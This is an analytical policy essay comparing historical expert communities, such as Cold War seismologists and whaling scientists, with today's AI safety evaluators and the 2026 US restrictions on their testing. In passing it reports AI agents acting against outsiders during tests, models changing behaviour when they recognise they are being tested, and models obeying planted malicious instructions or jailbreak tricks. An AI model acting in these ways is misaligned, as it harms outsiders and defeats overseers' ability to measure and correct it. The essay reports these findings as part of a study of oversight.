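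The strategists could not measure the risk of nuclear war. The treaty instead limited launchers and radars, which satellites could count. Experts may therefore be able to persuade governments with an untested theory, but an agreement still needs something each side can check.

### Seismologists who split by nationality

In November 1959, American, Soviet and British scientists met in Geneva to assess how well seismographs could detect underground nuclear tests. They had new recordings from American explosions. In *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, Barth recounts how the Americans and Soviets disagreed about the instruments, which readings to discard, and how to calculate an explosion's magnitude.

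This mattered because their formulas diverged for small explosions. Let *Y* be an explosion's yield in kilotons and *M* its seismic magnitude. The Americans thought that *M* = 3.65 + log *Y* fitted the data, while the Soviets preferred *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*. The two formulas give the same magnitude at about 45 kilotons, but at 1 kiloton, where log *Y* is zero, the American formula gives 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2.

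Weak earthquakes are far more common than strong ones, so this gap greatly changed how many earthquakes a monitoring system would have to tell apart from a small test. The Americans estimated that 25,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion, while the Soviets' final estimate was 3,000. The Soviet figure made a test ban look easy to verify, which suited a government that wanted an immediate ban, while the American figure made it look hard.

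The scientists may all have been sincere. Barth found no evidence that the Americans were instructed to emphasize disagreement or that the Soviets doubted their own arguments. The physicist Hans Bethe supported arms control, yet he defended a theory that implied a ban would be harder to verify, because setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. The evidence was thin enough to allow more than one interpretation, and every scientist's position matched his nationality. In 1963 the governments banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

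### Twenty years of joint tests

After another meeting of experts in 1973, two Swedish researchers, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, concluded that occasional meetings would achieve little. *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025) describes how their idea of a permanent group won support in Geneva, where the disarmament conference set up the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) in July 1976. According to *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009), non-nuclear and nonaligned states had insisted on the group, partly to answer the claim that no one could verify a ban on underground tests.

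Most of the group's members were seismologists, and they came from both Cold War blocs and nonaligned countries. By 1991, according to the Conference on Disarmament, experts from China, India, Iran and Pakistan had presented research to the group. None of these four countries belongs to the AI Network.

The group soon agreed on a design that included more than 50 seismic stations around the world, a system for exchanging data, and international centers to process the data. Each station would routinely report brief measurements, such as when a signal arrived and how strong it was, and would send full recordings on request. In the 1970s the stations could send only the brief measurements, by telex over a network built for weather reports.

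The seismologists then tested the design in many small trials and three large ones. Dahlman (2013) describes the large trials in *How Can Science Support a Process Towards a World Free of Nuclear Weapons?*, drawing on his experience as the group's second chairman.

| Large test | Participation | How the system worked |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 75 stations in 37 countries | Stations sent brief measurements to centers in Moscow, Stockholm and Washington |
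| 1991 | About the same | Stations also sent full recordings, and Canberra became a fourth center |
| 1995–2000 | 43 primary and 90 auxiliary stations; 60 countries took part | One center near Washington processed the data until the treaty's own center took over |

Agreement was easier than in 1959 because instruments had improved and the tests mainly used natural earthquakes, which let countries share data without giving away military secrets. It also helped that no treaty depended on the result. Dahlman stresses that governments did not regard the group's work as a commitment to negotiate.

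The members also knew each other well. They met for four weeks a year and had only two chairmen in 20 years. Console recalls that one American member invited the whole group to a reception at his hotel every session. The AI institutes' three joint exercises, by contrast, all took place within nine months.

### From the laboratory to the treaty

The seismologists had access to decision-makers because they reported directly to the conference that would negotiate any treaty. When the conference began negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1994, its mandate included taking the group's work into account, according to an excerpt published by the Acronym Institute. Some members also became negotiators, including Peter Marshall, a British seismologist who had belonged to the group since 1976 and who coordinated the talks on the monitoring system.

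AI evaluators can learn from Marshall's method. The scientists prepared six options for the system, based on explosions of three sizes, and Marshall explained what each would mean for policy and cost. The negotiators chose a system designed around explosions of 1 kiloton. The scientists showed governments what different levels of protection would require, without telling them how much risk to accept. The Network has not yet offered governments a comparable set of choices.

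The resulting monitoring system closely followed the group's design and became the model for networks that detect radioactive material and the sound of explosions in the ocean and the air. When North Korea tested a device with a yield of less than 1 kiloton in October 2006, more than 20 stations recorded the explosion, and two weeks later a station about 7,000 kilometers away in Canada detected radioactive gas from it. Many of the seismologists later worked for the organization that runs the system or represented their countries there.

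However, the seismologists did not bring about the decision to negotiate. Johnson attributes it mainly to the end of the Cold War, the approaching deadline for extending the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and pauses in testing by the Soviet Union, France and the United States, which public campaigns had helped to secure. The United States had blocked negotiations since 1981, and five more years of joint seismology would probably not have changed its position.

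Politics also determined other parts of the treaty. China and the United States settled the rules for on-site inspections between themselves. The treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and India, one of the 44, refused to sign. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999. Opponents had criticized its verification system, even though the system met the American negotiators' requirements. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 25 and Beyond* suggests separating the monitoring system from the fate of the treaty, which is still not in force.

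On balance, the seismologists gave governments a monitoring system they could adopt quickly once they wanted a test ban. VERTIC's *Defining a Group of Scientific Experts for Disarmament Verification* (2017) also credits them with keeping the idea of a ban alive when governments had little interest in one. Both forms of influence are important, but neither required the seismologists to want the same policy. Their governments disagreed about whether to ban tests at all, so they worked together on building a monitoring system that worked. The AI institutes' shared project is similarly limited, and the seismologists' example suggests that such a project can still matter if governments later decide to act.

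### Do AI evaluators meet the same conditions?

The four cases suggest six conditions that help experts influence policy: uncertainty, a shock, access to decision-makers, posts inside government, consensus, and a measurable quantity. Not every successful group met all of them. No nuclear crisis preceded the test ban talks, for example, and the arms control strategists had no measure of the danger they feared. The table compares the earlier groups with AI evaluators on these conditions and on two features of what each group studied.

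| Condition | Earlier groups | AI evaluators | Does the parallel hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Ministers could not judge the danger themselves | Ministers cannot judge what new models can do | Yes |
| A shock | The Antarctic ozone loss; none before the test ban talks | AI agents acted against outsiders in July 2026, without causing real-world harm | Partly |
| Access to decision-makers | The seismologists reported to the negotiating forum | UK AISI briefs the prime minister; the Network reports to no negotiating body | Partly |
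| Posts inside government | Experts held posts in ministries and later in the treaty organization | Members are officials, but leaders of the US center change often | Mostly |
| Consensus | On the monitoring design; less complete on ozone and arms control | On how to measure, but not on what results imply | Partly |
| A measurable quantity | Chlorine, missile launchers, seismic signals | Test scores, which vary with prompts, tools and the model's awareness of a test | Weakly |
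| A stable object of study | Rock and air behave the same way for decades | Developers replace models within months | No |
| Open access to the object | Scientists could sample the air and record explosions from abroad | Developers own the leading models and decide who may examine them | No |

The most serious difference is the speed of change. The monitoring system in the 1996 treaty is based on a design from 1978. The seismologists could wait more than six years between their first two large tests because earthquakes had not changed in the meantime. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, it would double about 15 times over the same interval. The trend is unlikely to last that long, but even a two-year program of joint tests might end with findings about models that few people still use.

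Dahlman warns that if a treaty fixes the details of a seismic monitoring system, scientists' own networks may surpass it and make it obsolete. An AI agreement that named particular benchmarks would probably go out of date much sooner. It would be safer to agree on how evaluators choose and replace their tests, though governments would then be promising to accept results from tests they had not yet seen.

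Experts may be unable to check an organization's claims when it owns what they need to study. After the first contained underground nuclear test in 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission announced that no instrument more than 400 kilometers away had detected it. Scientists objected, and the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometers. The commission controlled the bomb and the test site, but scientists could challenge its claim because instruments elsewhere could record the seismic waves. AI evaluators can check developers' claims this independently only for models already on the market.

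Seismologists could also find out whether they had been right. After the Cold War, researchers compared the records of NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic array, with the American and Soviet lists of tests. According to PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, NORSAR had detected every test on them. AI evaluators have no comparable list of what models can do. Developers' records of dangerous behavior in real use could serve a similar purpose, but only if developers let outsiders see them.

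Seismologists also had to allow for deception, because a state could try to hide a nuclear test. But the state would have had to dig an enormous cavity without anyone noticing. An AI model that recognizes it is being tested may change its behavior on its own, without anyone making a comparable effort.

### Too few cases, and mostly successes

Researchers have mostly studied experts who had some influence, which makes it hard to tell what caused their success. Suppose 40 groups of experts had access to ministers and eight of them changed policy. Someone who studied only those eight would find access in every case and might conclude that it was decisive, although the other 32 groups had access too and did not change policy. No one has a full list of the expert groups that governments ignored, so the true success rate is unknown.

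The 1992 special issue that established the theory covered only five epistemic communities and two similar groups. Its comparisons between countries with and without active experts help, but four cases are too few to show which of six conditions mattered most, especially when several were present at once.

Seismologists' two attempts to reach agreement, which failed in 1959 and succeeded after 1976, come closest to a controlled comparison because the subject and the main governments were the same. They suggest that regular contact and joint tests help experts agree, but better instruments, more data and less political pressure may have helped just as much the second time.

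Dahlman chaired the GSE and Console belonged to it, so both have reason to think well of its work. Johnson led Greenpeace's campaign for a test ban from 1988 to 1992 and gives much of the credit for the treaty to public campaigns. Yet Johnson describes the scientists' work on the monitoring system as the most genuinely multilateral part of the negotiations, and reports that campaigners had little to do with that work. Johnson's account is better evidence of the seismologists' influence than their own recollections, though it concerns the design of the system and not the decision to ban tests.

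## When have expert communities split, been overruled or become politicized?

The experts who shaped policy on ozone and nuclear arms control mostly kept their influence, so their history can't show how experts lose it. Four other groups did worse. Campaigners outvoted whale scientists. Economists planning the postwar world agreed about money but not trade. European officials withheld a veterinary panel's report. American voters divided over climate change while climate scientists increasingly agreed. The causes differed, so anyone watching AI evaluators should look for several warning signs.

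### Whaling: overruled from both sides

The International Whaling Commission began work in 1949 under a treaty meant both to conserve whales and to develop the whaling industry. *The Effectiveness of the International Whaling Commission* (Andresen, 1993) divides the commission's history into three phases, partly by how closely its decisions followed scientific advice.

Whaling nations dominated the first phase. The commission limited the yearly Antarctic catch to 16,000 "blue whale units". One unit was one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales, based on how much oil each species yielded. Three scientists had more or less guessed the figure. One recalled that the other two preferred it to 15,000 or 20,000 because it "looked more reliable". The limit wasn't divided among countries, so their fleets raced each other for whales. Most of the commission's scientists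 came to think the limit was too high, but they couldn't say by how much, and the commission left it unchanged. When they proposed definite cuts in the early 1960s, the commission at first refused. By 1965 the catch had fallen to about 4,500 units because the whales were running out.

The scientists gained influence only then. In 1967 the commission set a quota below their estimate of the sustainable yield for the first time, and in the mid-1970s it began to manage each stock according to its condition. Peterson (1992), in *Whalers, cetologists, environmentalists, and the international management of whaling*, finds that the cetologists shaped particular policies only in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Their advice had improved, but the Antarctic industry had also shrunk to two countries, so fewer governments had a reason to resist the advice.

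The scientists' influence did not last. In 1972, a UN conference had called for a 10-year moratorium on commercial whaling. Any state could join the commission, even if it did not hunt whales, and a three-fourths majority could change the rules. Many did join, and in 1982 the commission voted to set commercial quotas at zero from 1986. Cetologists could use their models to estimate how many whales a fleet might safely take, but many campaigners objected to killing whales at all. Andresen finds it very hard to say whether the science supported the decision, because science and policy had become so entangled by then.

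Scientists later developed a cautious formula for setting whale catch limits. The International Whaling Commission's Scientific Committee unanimously recommended it, but the commission would not adopt it, and the committee's chair, Philip Hammond, resigned in protest in 1993. Animal People's *Whales for missiles* (1994) reports that the commission provisionally accepted the formula a year later. The commission has never used it to set commercial quotas. Norway resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan resumed it in 2019 after leaving the commission.

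Andresen's *Science and policy in the International Whaling Commission* (2019) describes the environmental movement as having "hijacked" the commission. That description favors the whalers, since the new members were entitled to join and vote. But Bailey (2008) argues that the campaigners' norm against commercial whaling never became fully established, partly because no epistemic community emerged to support it.

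Peterson says the cetologists kept enough influence in every period to rule out the most extreme options. This is hard to test and seems doubtful for the later years. The 1982 decision was formally temporary, pending a review of whale stocks by 1990, but it is still in force.

### The postwar economy: agreement where few politicians were looking

For the 1992 special issue, the political scientist G. John Ikenberry studied the British and American economists who planned the postwar economic order during the Second World War. Haas treats the study as a limiting case, in which experts could agree only on matters "removed from the political whirl".

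The US State Department wanted Britain to give up imperial preference, the system of lower tariffs within its empire, but many British politicians refused. Exchange rates were a more obscure subject than trade. John Maynard Keynes at the British Treasury and Harry Dexter White at the US Treasury each drafted a plan for stable currencies and for loans to countries short of foreign exchange. Both wanted governments to be free to pursue full employment at home. Forty-four countries adopted a compromise between the plans at Bretton Woods in 1944. The proposed International Trade Organization failed because Congress never approved its charter.

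The experts agreed that there should be a monetary fund, but the power of the United States, the main creditor, still affected its size. Keynes's plan would have let countries in deficit borrow up to about $26 billion, much of it in effect from the United States. White's plan, the American one, proposed a fund of about $5 billion. The final figure was $8.8 billion, much closer to what the United States wanted.

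Dunlop also describes the economists as a community that decision-makers assembled to help move away from unregulated free trade, so they were not independent of politics to begin with. They may have agreed partly because their governments had picked people who would agree.

Experts agree more easily on obscure subjects, perhaps because politicians stay away, either because they don't understand the subject or because they don't yet see the political drawbacks. If the second explanation is right, agreement will weaken once the drawbacks become clear. Haas reports that early studies of technical cooperation found this pattern, with governments becoming less willing to coordinate as they learned the political drawbacks.

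### Beef hormones: who chooses the experts?

European farmers used hormones to make cattle grow faster. In 1981, after inspectors in Italy found traces of a cancer-causing hormone in baby food and school meals, the European Community banned that hormone and others like it. The European Commission then asked scientists whether five more were safe. Dunlop (2010), in *Epistemic communities and two goals of delegation*, reconstructs what happened from documents and 38 interviews.

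The Commission's agriculture department interfered little with the first panel. The panel's chairman, the British scientist Eric Lamming, invited leading specialists, and they chose their own methods and timetable. They relied on laboratory evidence and assumed that farmers would use the hormones properly. In their interim report, they found that the three natural hormones would add no risk under good farming practice, but they wanted more data on the two synthetic ones.

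Consumer groups and the European Parliament instead wanted to know what would happen if farmers gave animals too much of the hormones, or if people ate the meat for decades. The Commission also had an economic reason to favor a ban, because Europe was producing more beef than it could sell. The Commission moved to prohibit all five hormones, canceled the panel's last meeting and did not publish the final report, which found all five safe. In 1987 the scientists presented their findings at a veterinary conference, even though doing so broke their confidentiality agreements.

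The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the World Trade Organization. In 1998 its appeals body upheld the main ruling against the EU but gave it 15 months to produce a proper risk assessment, which could consider misuse and weak enforcement. This time the Commission's consumer protection department selected the panel, wrote its question and set the deadline. The toxicologists, veterinarians and animal welfare scholars it chose knew little of each other's work. In 1999 they concluded that all six hormones under review posed an unacceptable risk, while most experts elsewhere still thought them safe.

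There is no sign that anyone told the second panel what to conclude. One member insisted that "the tail did not wag the dog", and Dunlop accepts that the panel's views were its own. But officials who choose the experts, the question and the publication date have little need to interfere with the answer. An outsider who reads only the final report will find sincere scientists reasoning carefully, but can't see who was left out or which earlier report was held back.

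Dunlop had expected the independent panel to make policy more credible, but the opposite happened. The first panel failed to convince the European public, which was worried about risks the panel had not studied. The second shared the public's caution, and the ban it supported was popular, with the European Parliament backing it by 366 to 0 in one vote. Dunlop warns that independence may matter more where the public has no strong view. The second panel was also less persuasive abroad, since the international food standards body and Britain's veterinary advisers disagreed with it.

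Officials suppressed a scientific report, but the first panel had also left out misuse, the cause of the original scare. AI evaluators could make a similar mistake. If they test only how a model behaves when used as intended, politicians worried about criminals will look for other advisers.

### Climate: more consensus, more division

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has had almost everything the cetologists lacked. Two UN bodies set it up in 1988, and its members are governments. Hundreds of scientists review the research for each report, and government delegates approve the summary line by line. The panel found a "discernible" human influence on the climate in 1995, and by 2021 it called human influence on warming "unequivocal".

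Between 1997 and 2008 the IPCC published two increasingly confident reports, but American opinion split by party. In 1997 roughly half of Republicans and half of Democrats told the polling firm Gallup that global warming was already having effects. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two-fifths of Republicans did. The US Senate voted 95–0 in 1997 against joining any climate treaty that exempted developing countries from limits, and in 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, which exempted them.

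Haas argued in *When Does Power Listen to Truth?* (2004) that governments act on scientific knowledge when they find it credible, consider the process behind it fair, and face a decision it bears on. In his view, scientists should reach their conclusions at a distance from politics, and people whom officials trust should then deliver them. The IPCC falls short of this standard because governments nominate its authors and negotiate the wording of its summaries. Defenders of the procedure answer that a government can't easily disown a text it has approved.

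Other scholars think Haas expects too much of consensus. *Climate Change and Knowledge Politics* (Grundmann, 2007) compares the United States with Germany. Both had the same IPCC reports, but only Germany accepted deep cuts in emissions. *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (Sarewitz, 2004) argues that nature is complicated enough for each side to find sound facts in its favor, so more research can prolong a dispute that is really about values. *When Does Science Matter?* (Lidskog and Sundqvist, 2015) objects that science and policy develop together, so scientists can't finish the science first and then hand it to policymakers.

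Surveys partly support the skeptics. Kahan and colleagues (2012) questioned about 1,500 American adults and found that cultural outlook divided people over climate risk most sharply among those who knew the most science. But van der Linden and colleagues (2015) found that telling Americans how many climate scientists agree slightly increased their support for action. So knowing about a consensus can change some minds, but probably not enough to overcome party loyalty.

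Grundmann's comparison is the hardest for Haas to answer. The IPCC's design was the same for both countries, so it can't explain why they acted differently. The difference must have come from domestic factors, such as the strength of the fossil fuel industry or of green parties. Haas could still be right that a more independent panel would have had more influence in both countries.

A government that dislikes a consensus can also find other experts, even if only a few disagree with it. Dunlop cites a study of AIDS policy in South Africa, where a "counter-epistemic community" disputed the mainstream account of the disease and recommended radically different policies.

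### Predictions for AI evaluators

The table lists predictions about AI evaluators based on these cases and the seismologists' split of 1959. Two years, until December 2028, seems a reasonable period for testing the predictions.

| What may be happening | Earlier case | What one should see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments overrule evaluators to permit more | Whaling before 1965 | Institutes agree that a model needs a safeguard, and ministers let developers release it without one | Ministers act on the finding or publish a technical reply |
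| Governments overrule evaluators to forbid more | Whaling after 1982 | Legislators ban models that evaluators had judged manageable | Restrictions match what evaluators recommended |
| Evaluators split by country | Seismologists in 1959 | Institutes with the same data draw different conclusions, each matching its government's policy | Disagreements cut across countries or end when institutes compare records |
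| Officials use findings selectively | Beef hormones | Officials replace panels, narrow their questions or withhold unwelcome reports | Publication does not depend on the result |
| Evaluators agree only on technical matters | The postwar economy | Joint guidance covers methods but never says how much risk is too much | Members agree on a limit that constrains a leading developer |

Selective use is the hardest to detect, because the evidence is what officials did not publish. Suppose a government commissions 20 evaluations, of which 10 support its policy and 10 do not. It publishes eight of the supportive ones and two of the others. If it had picked the 10 at random, a split at least this favorable would occur about 1% of the time. But an outsider can do this calculation only with a list of all 20. The public learned of the first hormone panel's findings because its members broke their agreements.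 A public register that listed each evaluation before it began would make such leaks less necessary.

If two governments treat the same model differently, their evaluators may have split over the test results, or the governments may be overruling evaluators who still agree. One could find out which by giving both countries' institutes the same transcripts and asking each for a conclusion before it sees the other's.

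The cases also support different conclusions about whether experts need independence to have influence. Haas's 2004 account implies that evaluators will lose influence as politicians gain control over them, whereas Dunlop's study implies that a government will listen more to experts it has chosen. Both could be right about different audiences, as the second hormone panel's experience suggests. If so, a government should follow its evaluators' advice more often as they move closer to it, while other countries rely on their results less. If foreign governments trusted them as much as before, Haas's account would look weaker.

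If Haas is right, governments should act more alike as better joint testing makes the institutes' results more consistent, but if Grundmann and Sarewitz, who are critics of consensus, are right, closer agreement should make little difference wherever action would be expensive for a powerful industry. Governments might adopt inexpensive measures in either case, so the informative cases will be those in which several institutes agree that a profitable model is dangerous.

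The whaling and postwar cases suggest that public attention can have opposite effects. In the economists' case, it made agreement harder and prevented the creation of the trade organization they had planned. In whaling, it produced a rule far stricter than the scientists' own formula. If AI becomes a leading election issue, the institutes will retreat to questions of method if they follow the economists' example, whereas legislators will impose limits without waiting for the institutes if the whaling pattern repeats.

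## Is evaluation already fragmenting and becoming politicized?

In 2026 the US government stopped its AI testing center from publishing reports, created a classified testing process and, for a few weeks, kept British evaluators away from new American models. These events look like political interference but could have more ordinary causes.

Officials who politicize evaluation release the findings that suit them and suppress or dismiss the rest. Officials worried about security restrict information that could help an attacker, treat similar cases alike and relax the restrictions once they have dealt with the danger. A government with new priorities moves staff, money and responsibilities regardless of test results. Fragmentation is separate and requires the evaluators themselves to split into camps with different standards or conclusions.

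### China's separate institute

China signed the declaration of the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, but it has never belonged to the Network. In February 2025, during the Paris AI summit, Chinese researchers launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as their counterpart to other countries' institutes. In a study for the Carnegie Endowment that year, Singer, Elmgren and Guest described it as a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and think tanks whose main job was to represent China abroad. It had no clear mandate to test models for the government, which is most of what UK AISI does.

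The Network began without China in 2024, so later US government actions did not cause China's absence. The governments also haven't always split into the same groups. China signed the Paris summit's declaration, while Britain and the United States declined to.

Individual experts have kept in contact across the divide. In April 2025 more than 100 researchers from 11 countries met in Singapore, and in May they published the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. It sorts research into three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after release. The researchers argued that even rivals have reasons to share some safety research, since an accident or a misused model could hurt all of them. According to *Wired*, the participants included staff of the American, British and Chinese institutes, as well as researchers from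 the leading American developers and Tsinghua University in Beijing.

The Singapore Consensus shows that Chinese and Western experts can agree on which questions to study. That is easier than agreeing on answers, and the participants did not commit their governments to anything. China has also nominated an expert to advise on the International AI Safety Report. A joint test by Chinese and Western government evaluators would be better evidence that they judge findings by the same standards, but none is on record.

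### What CAISI found in Chinese models

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. On September 30, CAISI published an evaluation of three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download. It compared them with four American models, three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. NIST's announcement reported these main results:

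- The best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than the best DeepSeek model for similar performance.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in their work.
- When the testers used a common trick for getting past safeguards, that DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
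- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results of CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation showed why relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The software developer Eric Hartford replied in *The Demonization of DeepSeek* (2025) that CAISI had found no spyware or hidden backdoor and had presented ordinary weaknesses of open models as a threat.

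CAISI had not claimed to find spyware. A company that lets an agent read its email has good reason to care whether a stranger's message can hijack the agent, whatever caused the weakness. But Hartford's objection somewhat weakens Lutnick's conclusion. DeepSeek's models were open, while only one of the four American models was, so part of the difference may come from how developers release and protect their models rather than from the country they work in.

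The test for Chinese Communist Party narratives is the easiest to call political, because the White House chose the question and the test covers only Chinese official narratives, so it can't show whether American models repeat American ones. Still, a government may reasonably want to know whether a popular model spreads another state's propaganda.

CAISI also changed what it chose to publish. In late 2024, under its first name, the center published tests of American models, run jointly with UK AISI. A letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) cites two later evaluations, both of Chinese models: the September 2025 evaluation and one of DeepSeek V4 Pro from May 1, 2026. Budd, a Republican, praised CAISI for helping businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". One innocent explanation for the imbalance is that American developers share their unreleased models with CAISI voluntarily and may expect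 discretion, whereas CAISI needs no one's permission to test a model it can download.

UK AISI has measured a similar gap. It estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to eight months, grouping models by how developers release them rather than by nationality. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, and open models follow the same curve, the best closed models could complete tasks about 1.7 to 3 times as long as the best open ones. UK AISI sees the lag as time for governments to prepare, whereas Lutnick saw the gap as a reason to buy American.

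These two uses of compatible evidence don't show that the evaluators disagree. The two institutes also tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in July 2026. But the DeepSeek evaluations show how a government can use sound measurements for a political purpose by choosing the question and writing the press release.

### A classified test of hacking ability

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security. It applies to models with advanced cyber capabilities. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) describe how the process is meant to work:

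1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency develop classified benchmarks and set a threshold.
2. The NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold and so count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers who choose to take part give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to anyone else.
4. The developers and the government may then select "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model early.

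An earlier draft of the order would have given the government a longer period of 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) emphasized that the order creates no compulsory licensing and that developers can release a model without government approval.

Security caution explains much of this. If the test questions were known, an attacker would learn which attacks the NSA takes most seriously, and a developer could train a model to avoid the threshold. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* points out that the early look also gives developers a chance to fix flaws before the model's public release.

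Classification weakens the science, though. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Suppose the threshold were 50% on a test of 100 tasks, and a model completed 46. The standard error would be about 5 points, so the model might well pass on another set of similar tasks. An outside assessor would notice this and ask for more tasks. The federation proposes using federally funded research centers as outside assessors, because they already hold security clearances and do not depend on developers' money. It also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order contains none.

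The order also affects the Network, because most members cannot see a classified American benchmark and so can't adopt it as a common standard, however good it is. If the most important American tests move into the order's classified process, CAISI could continue to endorse the Network's guides while the US government relied on methods its partners had never examined. Evaluation would then be fragmenting because of secrecy, not disagreement. This has not clearly happened yet, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that assessments under the order may build on CAISI's existing evaluations.

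The government finished the testing framework by its early August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports that many details were confidential, and CBS News reported on September 10 that the framework was still unreleased.

The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the White House's cyber office later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, published by early November.

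Secrecy about test questions is easy to defend, but it is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing which agency contacts a developer, how long a review lasts or what follows a bad result. Some of these details may involve companies' confidential business, and the government may have given reasons that outsiders would accept. Even so, only developers and officials can currently judge whether anyone follows the framework.

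### The halt to CAISI's reports

On June 9, a week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models. According to Gizmodo's summary of the story, the pause was to last while the government carried out the order, and CAISI would continue to test models internally and share results with other agencies. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of the officials who gave the instruction. A White House spokeswoman did not deny the report and said only that numerous agencies contributed to the president's AI agenda.

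Other evidence has since supported the report. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, found that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that, in August, Congress had started asking why. Budd's letter of June 26 is less useful as confirmation, because he was responding to the newspaper. But it is good evidence that the dispute did not simply follow party lines, since Budd supported the order and praised the NSA, yet asked Cairncross to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible".

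The security explanation has some support. According to the *Journal*, the direction came as officials grew concerned that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons. A detailed report on such a model might show attackers what to try. But officials could have withheld only the details that might help attackers, as Canada's institute recommends. The halt also covers reports on Chinese models that anyone can already download and test.

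The length of the halt is also hard to explain. If CAISI had to stay silent while officials carried out the order, one would have expected reports to resume after the officials finished the framework in August, but the reports had still not resumed three months later.

Rivalry between departments fits the record better. The *Journal* described the order as a victory for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Cairncross, and some officials complained that it gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. On this reading, CAISI lost its public role because other offices had taken charge of the subject.

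The strongest evidence of politicization would be a finding that the administration wanted to hide, and no one has identified one. The last evaluation that Budd cites was of a Chinese competitor's model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and was unlikely to embarrass the White House. Even so, the halt makes later politicization easier. If CAISI now found a serious danger in an American model, officials would not need to suppress the report, because they have already stopped the reports in general.

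### Who may test American models first?

The dispute over British access followed two earlier steps toward government control of who may use new models. On June 12, Lutnick ordered Anthropic by letter to stop exporting Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 and to prevent foreign nationals from using them. Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026) reports that the administration feared Chinese or Russian intelligence services might obtain the models and use them for cyberattacks. Anthropic disabled both models. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, called the ban "chaotic".

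In July, CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which companies and organizations could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reproduces the story, which is based on two unnamed sources. A White House official told CNBC that the government does not give approvals for releases.

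On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Its sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The next day a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

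*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) adds evidence from two named organizations. Anthropic had announced that its new model, Mythos 5.1, was available only to a set of American organizations and that it was working with the government to include foreign partners. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the model. It is therefore well established that Anthropic withheld the model, but there is less evidence about what OpenAI did, since it declined to comment.

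The reversal is less well documented. Most accounts repeat an October 11 *Telegraph* report that the administration had dropped its request, and that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for this behind the scenes. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the administration, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions about it. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) describes the decision as covering Google DeepMind's models too, but it also cites the *Telegraph*.

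In December, UK AISI published results for a pre-release version of Anthropic's next model, Mythos 5.2, which is better evidence that it had regained at least some access. This does not confirm the story about Narayan's lobbying, which still depends on one newspaper.

The interruption may have lasted longer than the often-repeated figure of 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri use that figure for the time before access was restored, and it is exactly the time between Politico's report and the *Telegraph*'s. Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1 when Politico published its story, and Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

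Part of the administration's explanation was that it wanted to secure American systems before foreign partners received a model that might be able to attack them. This concern has some merit, since every additional organization with access is another place from which someone could steal a model. UK AISI had also recently disclosed that agents had acted against outsiders during its tests, although no American official is known to have given this as a reason. Geoffrey Irving, by then UK AISI's former chief scientist, warned in October that the companies themselves could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he was right, keeping the models from the British would have removed only a small part of the risk.

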